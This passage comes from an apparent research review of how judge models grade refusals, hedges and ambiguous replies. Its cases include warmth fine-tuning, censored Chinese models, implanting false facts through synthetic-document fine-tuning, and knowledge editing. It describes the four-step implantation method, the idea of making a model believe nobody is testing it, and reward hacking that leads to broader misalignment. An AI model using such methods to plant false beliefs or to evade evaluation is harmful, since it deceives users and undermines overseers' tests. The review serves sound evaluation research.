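These rules are lenient towards hedged answers and unclear about several other kinds of reply. If the stored incorrect answer to the Hibbett question were Boston University, "Either the University of Massachusetts Amherst or Boston University" would meet the conditions for both grades. A reply of "I don't know" would not meet the conditions for either grade.

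A rule that accepts any correct part also favours longer replies, which have more chances to include one. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but this difference in length had little effect on the result. Warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 points after the researchers adjusted for task and model, and by 7.0 points after they also adjusted for length.

Two of the researchers graded 235 replies to check the judge. They agreed with each other on 95.7% (κ of 0.917). The judge agreed with one researcher on 90.2% (κ of 0.814) and with the other on 86.0% (κ of 0.733). Ibrahim and colleagues report an average κ of 0.821, but this includes the agreement between the two researchers. The judge's average κ with the researchers was 0.774.

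The judge therefore disagreed with a human grader on 10–14% of the replies, which is more than the average effect of warmth. But errors at the same rates for both versions would only shrink the measured difference. To create a false difference, the judge would have to grade warm replies more harshly than plain ones of equal accuracy. The sample included replies at different levels of warmth, but the agreement figures combine them, so they can't rule out this bias.

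GPT-4o may also have favoured its own original replies, as Krumdick and colleagues' judges did. Such a bias could affect only one of the five comparisons, and the increase in errors was larger for Mistral, Qwen and Llama 70B than for GPT-4o.

### Refusals before and after warmth training

GPT-4o graded with only two grades, neither of them for non-answers, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a program to find these replies. It searched for phrases such as "I cannot", "I am unable", "as an AI" and "I do not have", to catch both safety refusals and admissions of ignorance. The researchers excluded the replies it found from three of the tasks.

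Refusals counted as correct on the disinformation questions. A model that refuses to discuss whether Hitler escaped to Argentina has not spread the claim that he did, so this rule suits a test of whether models promote falsehoods. It would be a poor rule for TriviaQA, which tests knowledge.

The table compares errors on plain questions with refusals in every condition, including questions with personal remarks. The refusal rates are calculated from the researchers' counts, assuming that the dataset sizes they give apply to each version of each model.

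| Model | Refusals, three factual tasks | Refusals, disinformation | Errors, plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% → 0.4% | 2.4% → 2.5% | 29.3% → 29.5% |
| Mistral Small | 0.4% → 1.2% | 0.3% → 2.2% | 17.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.7% → 0.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% | 17.3% → 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0% → 0.5% | 2.5% → 0.4% | 21.5% → 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.4% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 8.2% → 12.2% |

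Refusals were too rare to explain the overall result. Across the five models, the average refusal rate on the factual tasks fell from 1.1% to 0.6%, while the average error rate on plain questions rose by 6.8 points. If the models refused plain questions at the same rate, the increase would be about 6.3 points with refusals counted as wrong and about 6.8 with refusals counted as harmless.

The researchers seem to have dropped a question for both the original and the fine-tuned version of a model whenever either one refused. The original Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions is 78.46% in the comparison with the warm version and 78.25% in the comparison with the cold one, so the questions it was graded on probably depended on what the other version did. The dataset sizes also imply about 6,800 missing replies in the main analysis, nearly twice the 3,625 that the program found.

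The dropped questions cannot explain most of the increase in errors. At most about 1.7% of the factual questions were dropped. Even if the original versions had got all of those wrong and the warm versions had got all of them right, the average increase would still be about 5 points.

Llama 8B is the only model for which counting refusals as wrong could change which version has the higher error rate. The original and warm versions differed by only 0.2 points on plain questions, and the original refused more often. With refusals counted as wrong, the error rate would be about 30.7% for the original and about 29.8% for the warm version. Neither difference is large enough to mean much.

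A more serious concern is that the program may not recognize a warm refusal. Refusals were one of six equally sampled categories in the training data, and the prompt for rewriting them asked for contractions. "I do not have that information" matches the program's list, but "I don't have that information" and "I don't know" don't. The program could also count a sympathetic reply as a refusal, because "I can't imagine how worried you must be" contains one of the listed phrases. Such mistakes were common in the similar program that Moon tested.

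This could matter most on MedQA. The original Llama models were recorded as refusing 5.1% (8B) and 4.5% (70B) of the medical questions, and their warm versions 0.4%. Warmth training may have made the models more willing to give medical advice. Or the warm models may have refused just as often, but in friendlier words. Those refusals would then have gone to the judge, which might have marked them incorrect, adding up to 4.7 percentage points to a warm Llama model's error rate.

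But it could not account for the whole effect. Across all five models, refusals on MedQA fell by 1.7 points and errors rose by 8.6. Mistral and Qwen, which had the largest increases in errors on plain questions, refused slightly more medical questions after training.

The program also detected only refusals, not other ways of avoiding the question. When asked whether Denver's airport hides a secret headquarters, the warm Llama 8B called the idea speculative, said nobody had officially confirmed it, and encouraged the user to "keep exploring". This reply neither accepts nor rejects the theory. If warmth training produced more replies like this, some of the added errors may be evasions that the judge had to give one of its two grades.

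### Counting non-answers to rule them out

A simple way to deal with this problem is to count the non-answers and report the number. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) does this for a small model that advises students who want to study abroad. Hosen fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,274 conversations written by an older Google model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, then compared the result with the base model on 50 new questions.

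A judge scored each reply separately, without being told which model wrote it. The base model's reply scored higher on 23 questions and the fine-tuned model's on 9, with 18 ties. Hosen also checked four of the most sensitive disagreements against official sources. In all four, the fine-tuned model's reply contained a confident false statement and the base model's did not. One of these statements was that Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general graduate admissions test.

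To check whether the base model avoided errors by declining to answer, Hosen counted abstentions and hedged non-answers, including replies that only told the student to consult an official source. The base model gave 2 non-answers and the fine-tuned model gave 1. Even if the judge had preferred both of the base model's non-answers, the base model would still have led 21 to 9 on the other questions.

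This count rules out abstention as the explanation, but not caution, because a vague answer is not an abstention but is less likely to be false than a specific one. On a question about scholarships for Brazilian students in Bangladesh, the fine-tuned model named several that don't seem to exist, while the base model answered that they were uncommon and suggested alternatives. In the other three cases, though, the base model gave a definite, correct answer. On the Harvard question, it answered that applicants need a different test, the MCAT.

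Hosen chose the four cases from questions on which the judge's accuracy scores already differed, so they don't give an error rate, but they do show why the choice of reference matters. The training data and the stored answers to the 50 questions both came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and fine-tuning brought the model's replies closer to the stored answers in wording and meaning. Hosen checked 40 of the training answers and found errors in 11 to 16 of them. Comparing the replies only with the stored answers would have suggested that fine-tuning had improved the model.

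### Counting silence as wrong

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count "I don't know" as incorrect in *Self-Memory Alignment*. Their benchmark has 3,462 test questions based on popular entries in a Chinese online encyclopedia. They argue that a model has probably seen this material in training and should know the answers. They also report that only about 1% of replies were evasive, so the rule made little difference to the scores.

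That 1% is reassuring only for the replies they counted. If fine-tuning raised it to 10%, the measured error rate could rise by up to 9 points without any more false statements. Researchers who use this rule need to recount evasive replies after fine-tuning.

The rule can also affect training. Zhang and colleagues have a model answer each question several times, have a judge compare the answers with the reference, and then train the model to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones. If the judge treats "I don't know" as incorrect here too, the model can learn to prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", but not to prefer "I don't know" to a false answer. Such training is useful only for drawing out knowledge the model already has.

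### Grading models trained to censor topics

Some models avoid questions because their developers trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that refuse, deflect or give false answers when asked about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. It records refusals, omissions and false claims separately, because excluding the non-answers would remove part of the behaviour it measures.

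To find questions that produced false replies, the researchers first generated 960 questions, had Qwen3 32B answer each five times, and asked GPT-4.1 to score the replies from 0 to 100 without a reference answer. False information scored 0, a refusal 50 and a correct reply 100, and omissions didn't count as errors. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores and used 90 of them for the final test.

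A refusal scores higher than a falsehood on this scale. A question that the model always refuses therefore averages 50, while one that it usually answers falsely scores lower and is more likely to be included in the test. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false replies, because a mixture also shows that the model knows the answer. Because of this selection, the results can't show how common refusals are on censored topics in general.

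The reference for each question was a list of facts instead of a single answer. To build it, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answer each question 20 times. They split the replies into separate facts, removed duplicates, and had Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times, more than 1,500 in all. This should remove most invented details, but a mistake that both models shared could survive.

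Gemini 3 Flash then graded ten replies to each question. It first checked whether each reply was a refusal. If not, it gave the reply an honesty score from 0 to 100 for overall accuracy and completeness, and marked each reference fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted.

The fact counts show differences that the single score does not. The table compares two models under ordinary questioning. To count facts, the researchers combined all ten replies and treated a fact as mentioned if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

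| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average honesty score | 17.2 | 15.3 |
| Facts mentioned | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| Facts contradicted | 43.8% | 24.8% |
| Facts never mentioned | 29.8% | 49.1% |

The two models have almost equally bad honesty scores, but Qwen contradicted far more facts and DeepSeek omitted far more. The comparison again depends on how omitted facts are counted. If they count as wrong, both models have an error rate of about 74%. If they are excluded, the rates are 62% for Qwen and 49% for DeepSeek. If they are included but not counted as errors, the rates are 44% and 25%.

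A model can omit a fact without concealing it. GPT-4.1 mini mentioned only 82% of the reference facts in an average reply, even though the list came from its own replies. A short but honest answer would mention even fewer. The ten combined replies are a better test of what a model will reveal, and GPT-4.1 mini's mentioned 97.8% of the facts.

A list of facts also avoids some of the strict errors that a single reference causes. A true statement that isn't on the list neither raises nor lowers the fact count. But a false claim also goes uncounted unless it contradicts a listed fact. The honesty score can cover such claims because it rates the whole reply.

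For a separate test of lie detectors, Casademunt and colleagues labelled replies as truthful or untruthful. A truthful reply had to score above 50 for honesty, mention more than half of the facts and contradict none. An untruthful reply scored 50 or less, mentioned half of the facts or fewer, and could contain "any number of contradictions". Taken literally, that includes zero, so an evasive reply that contradicted no facts could receive the same label as a false one. The researchers excluded replies on which the measures conflicted, and found that other definitions gave broadly similar results.

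## Fine-tuning that teaches false facts: implanted and edited knowledge

Some researchers train a model to treat a false claim as true, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They want to know how far training can control what a model believes. Such control has uses in AI safety. For instance, a developer could make a model believe that nobody is testing it, then check whether it still behaves well.

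Fine-tuning on a false fact succeeds when the model gives the false answer. A judge that graded by what it learned in training would mark the true answer, "350°F", correct and the implanted answer, "450°F", incorrect, so the measured score would fall as the fine-tuning worked. A similar problem arises when the fact is true but newer than the judge's training data. The judge therefore has to grade only against the reference answer. GPT-4o often failed to do this when the reference was plainly false.

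### How synthetic documents implant a fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of invented texts that all take the false fact for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with supporting details and consequences.
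2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type. It writes the documents, criticizes them and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same tag at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the model brings up the fact too often in unrelated conversations.
4. They fine-tune the model to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, but not the tag itself.

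The documents for one fact come to about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) and cost about $80 to generate.

The facts varied in how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Category | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
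| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 |

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 they tried, and with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights in the model.

AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Prompted models often abandoned it when challenged, but models trained on synthetic documents usually kept to it, even when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false or when another model argued against it for four turns.

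The exceptions were mostly egregious facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The researchers also looked for signs of belief inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. After the model was trained on synthetic documents, the probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, again except for the most egregious implanted facts. A stricter probe, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, still missed all those from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

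When every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, belief fell only for the egregious facts.

### How the judge grades a belief

For open-ended questions, Slocum and colleagues give their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the question, the model's reply, and two descriptions of the world, one true and one false. The judge classifies the reply as fitting one description, the other, or neither clearly enough to tell.

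This design reduces the conflict between the judge's knowledge and the target, because the judge can match a reply recommending 450°F to the description that contains that figure without having to call the figure correct. But the judge may still be able to identify the true description, and could classify a borderline reply as matching it.

The judge labels a reply "ambiguous" if it doesn't clearly fit either description, such as a vague reply or one with invented details that match neither version. The prompt for practical tasks is stricter than the one for open-ended questions. It requires specific knowledge that the model could not have inferred from the task, and the judge must choose "ambiguous" when in doubt.

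### Rules for ambiguous replies

Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous replies. They report how often the model favoured the false version among the replies that clearly favoured one.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, adapted these tests but kept ambiguous replies in the total. Their Implanted Belief Rate is the share of all replies that express the false belief.

Suppose a judge grades 100 replies and finds that 45 express the false belief, 15 express the true one and 40 are ambiguous. The false-belief rate is 75% (45/60) if the researcher discards the ambiguous replies and 45% (45/100) if the researcher keeps them.

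The choice can also reverse a comparison between training methods. Suppose a second method produces 60 false, 30 true and 10 ambiguous replies. Its rate of false replies is lower than the first method's if ambiguous replies are discarded (67% against 75%), but higher if they are kept in the total (60% against 45%).

One test in both studies treats some unclear replies differently. It asks about a consequence of the false fact without mentioning the fact itself, such as temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. The judge is told which description is false, and counts a reply as belief in the true version if it is consistent with that version and contains none of the invented details. The reasoning is that a model that had never learned a surprising falsehood would not mention it.

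But a model that had learned the falsehood might not mention it either. If it recommended oven gloves and first-aid training without giving a temperature, the judge would record a true belief, even if the model would have answered "450°F" to a direct question.

This rule matters only if the researcher discards ambiguous replies. Suppose 30 of the 40 ambiguous replies in the example contain no invented details, so the judge now labels them true.

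| Treatment of the 30 replies | Rate if ambiguous replies are discarded | Rate if they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 45/60 = 75% | 45/100 = 45% |
| True belief | 45/90 = 50% | 45/100 = 45% |

Jose and Stastny's rate counts true and ambiguous replies only in the total, so moving replies between those two groups doesn't change it. This is useful because the line between them is unclear in their prompt, which classes a reply as ambiguous if it "contradicts key facts from either" description. Taken literally, that would cover most clear replies, since a reply that agrees with one description usually contradicts the other.

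Refusals raise the same issue. On open-ended questions about events after the cutoff, the original model in Slocum and colleagues' study refused to answer about 50% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 20%. The researchers excluded these refusals. If the two models had expressed the false belief in 60% and 90% of their remaining answers, the measured effect of training would have been 30 points. Counting refusals as answers that don't express the belief would have lowered the rates to 30% and 72% and increased the effect to 42 points.

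As with non-answers, the two rates measure different things. If a study reports the numbers of false, true and ambiguous replies, readers can calculate both.

A reply can also state the false fact clearly without showing belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. Before this training, the model, Qwen3-8B, often went along with such a fact but said that it came from the prompt. Their judge counts that as a failure, even if the model mentions the source only in its reasoning.

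Under this rule, the original model's belief rate on simple questions about new facts was 9%. It rose to 65% after training on documents covering 100 other facts, and to 86% with 10,000.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained with the same criterion, rewarding the model for using the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that it also makes the rate harder to trust, because a model could learn to hide the source without believing the fact any more deeply.

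### When a stated belief does not carry over

Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief would affect what a model learned later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Training that rewards this can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier researchers had found that a prompt describing reward hacking as acceptable could prevent the wider bad behavior, so Jose and Stastny put the same message into about 56,000 synthetic documents.

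After training on the documents, Llama 3.3 70B expressed the new belief more often than the original model in every test, including those that challenged the belief. But when the researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the score of the model trained on the documents rose from 0.298 to 0.432, and the ordinary model's score rose from 0.265 to 0.298. These figures exclude one test on which the documents had already greatly raised the score before the coding training.

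A high belief rate therefore didn't predict how the model would generalize. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could add a new association but not override the existing one between cheating and other bad behaviour. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their outcomes had the intended effect after the same kind of training. The evidence comes from one model and one training environment, with four or five runs per condition.

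The belief rates are also imprecise. Most tests had 40 questions, each asked once, so a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Two tests used multiple-choice answers that a program could grade. The effect went in the same direction as in the tests with a judge, but Jose and Stastny point out that this doesn't validate the judges.

### Edited facts and the 96% success rate

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers had reported success rates of about 96%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that these rates depended on an unrealistic test.

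One example question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the target answer is "Horacio Coppola". The usual test uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. If the edited model starts with the wrong first name, the test still supplies "Horacio", and the model can earn credit for "Coppola". The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the target and scores the share of tokens that match.

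Yang and colleagues instead let the model write its own answer until it stopped, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the result as correct or incorrect. They tested six editing methods on up to three models, making one edit at a time.

| Dataset | Usual test | Free answers graded by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

The researchers built the QAEdit dataset from three sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA. The 38.5% in their abstract is the average for one model, Llama 2 7B. When they made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate under the new test fell to about 10%.

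The judge probably didn't cause the low score on QAEdit by overruling the targets. Its targets are correct answers to questions the models had got wrong, so the judge's knowledge should rarely conflict with them. CounterFact uses false targets, but its score fell the least.

Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the test separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Their results are arranged here so that each row keeps the changes above it. The last column averages five editing methods, including ROME and WISE, which are also shown separately.

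| Change to the test | ROME | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.0% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| Let the model write without teacher forcing | 85.1% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| Replace token matching with the judge | 78.3% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Let the model finish its answer | 55.6% | 10.8% | 34.4% |

Replacing token matching with the judge lowered the average by about 7 points, while letting the model finish its answers lowered it by 20. These amounts would probably differ if the changes were made in another order, but most of the drop clearly came from how the model produced its answers.

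The last step still depends on the judge's rules. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times. The judge's prompt lists repeating the right answer as an example of an incorrect reply, so this reply would fail despite containing the edited fact. The new score therefore depends on both whether the model gives the fact and whether it can stop afterwards.

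### The objection to judging long answers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that this use of a judge introduces significant bias because the judge compares texts of very different lengths. Most editing targets are shorter than 5 tokens, but the tests often let the model write up to 512.

Their own results for 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B suggest that the effect can go either way.

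| Model | Exact match, teacher forcing | Exact match, free answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

The unedited model and AlphaEdit scored higher with the judge than with exact match, presumably because the judge accepted different wording. But RLEdit scored 13.6 points lower with the judge, which is odd because a reply that exactly matches the target should also pass the judge. The judge may have rejected some replies because of text after the answer, or the two tests may have used different prompts and produced different replies.

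AlphaEdit's lead over RLEdit depends heavily on the scoring method. It is 5.5 points under exact match with free answers and 25.5 points under the judge. A rule to ignore harmless additions, like the one in SimpleQA Verified's prompt, would probably reduce the problem, but the judge would still have to decide which additions contradict the target.

Gu and colleagues also argue that a judge grades only the text of a reply, and that this text doesn't prove the edit replaced the old knowledge. They gave edited models a choice between the original answer and the new one, sometimes with an option to express uncertainty. The models chose the new answer much less often than their scores on the usual tests suggested. In one example, a model wrote the edited answer, "DC Universe", but chose the old one, "New Gods", when given both.

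Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge model, so they avoid its errors. But choosing an option is still just a response to a prompt. If a model's multiple-choice answers disagree with its judge-graded answers, the edit works inconsistently, but we still can't tell which answers reflect what the model really believes.

Later research has achieved much better results when the model answers freely and a judge grades the answers. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage after the edit, in which the model writes complete answers and earns rewards for reaching the target. After 1,000 successive edits to Qwen 2.5 7B, this method reached a success rate of 75.1% on QAEdit, compared with 14.6% for the best older method tested.

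The experiments also suggest that earlier edits had stored more knowledge than the model's freely generated answers showed. On ZsRE, adding the second stage to an older editing method raised its success rate on Llama 3 8B from 16.6% to 62.9%. Applied to the unedited model, the same stage raised the rate only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Some of the improvement may come from better-formed answers, because the second stage also rewards concise replies without stray text.

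### Correcting a success rate for judge error

If a judge makes errors at known rates, a researcher can estimate the true success rate by solving the earlier formula for measured accuracy. Let *p* be the true share of replies that match the target, *t* the share of matching replies that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of non-matching replies that it accepts. The observed rate *o* is then:

*o* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

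Suppose training succeeds on 80% of replies, and the judge accepts 70% of matching replies and 2% of non-matching ones. The observed rate is:

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.564

The study would report 56.4% instead of 80%. Nearly all of the error comes from matching replies that the judge rejects, which is the error to expect from a judge that won't accept a false target. Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

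*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here that is (0.564 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or 0.80. The correction relies on several assumptions:

- **The judge is informative.** *t* must be higher than *f*. If they are equal, the observed rate contains no information about *p*.
- **The error rates fit the replies.** Researchers need to estimate *t* and *f* by grading a sample of similar replies by hand. Short, clear test sentences would probably make the judge look too accurate.
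- **The error rates are stable.** They must be the same for every model, fact and type of question that the correction covers.
- **Every reply counts.** Ambiguous replies must stay in the total as non-matching. If the researcher discards them, the formula no longer holds in general, because the judge may discard matching and non-matching replies at different rates.

In the example with 45 false, 15 true and 40 ambiguous replies, the formula therefore applies to the 45% of all replies that are false, not to the 75% obtained by excluding ambiguous replies. With the same judge, the corrected rate would be (0.45 − 0.02) / 0.68, or about 63%.

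The corrected rate depends heavily on *t*. If the observed rate is 56.4%, the corrected rate is 94% when *t* is 60% and 70% when *t* is 80%. The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides the margin of error by *t* − *f*. With 40 questions, a margin of about 15 points becomes about 23, even if the researcher knows *t* and *f* exactly.

Comparisons between facts need particular care because a judge may wrongly reject replies more often for some false facts than for others. Suppose a model expresses a plausible false fact and an absurd one equally often, in 80% of its replies. If the judge accepts 95% of matching replies about the plausible fact but only 70% of those about the absurd one, the observed rates are about 76% and 56%. The judge's errors would make the model seem to believe the absurd fact less.

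Slocum and colleagues found weaker belief in egregious facts, and such a judge would produce the same pattern. But their internal probes, which don't use a judge, also gave the weakest results for the most egregious facts, so judge error is unlikely to explain the whole difference.
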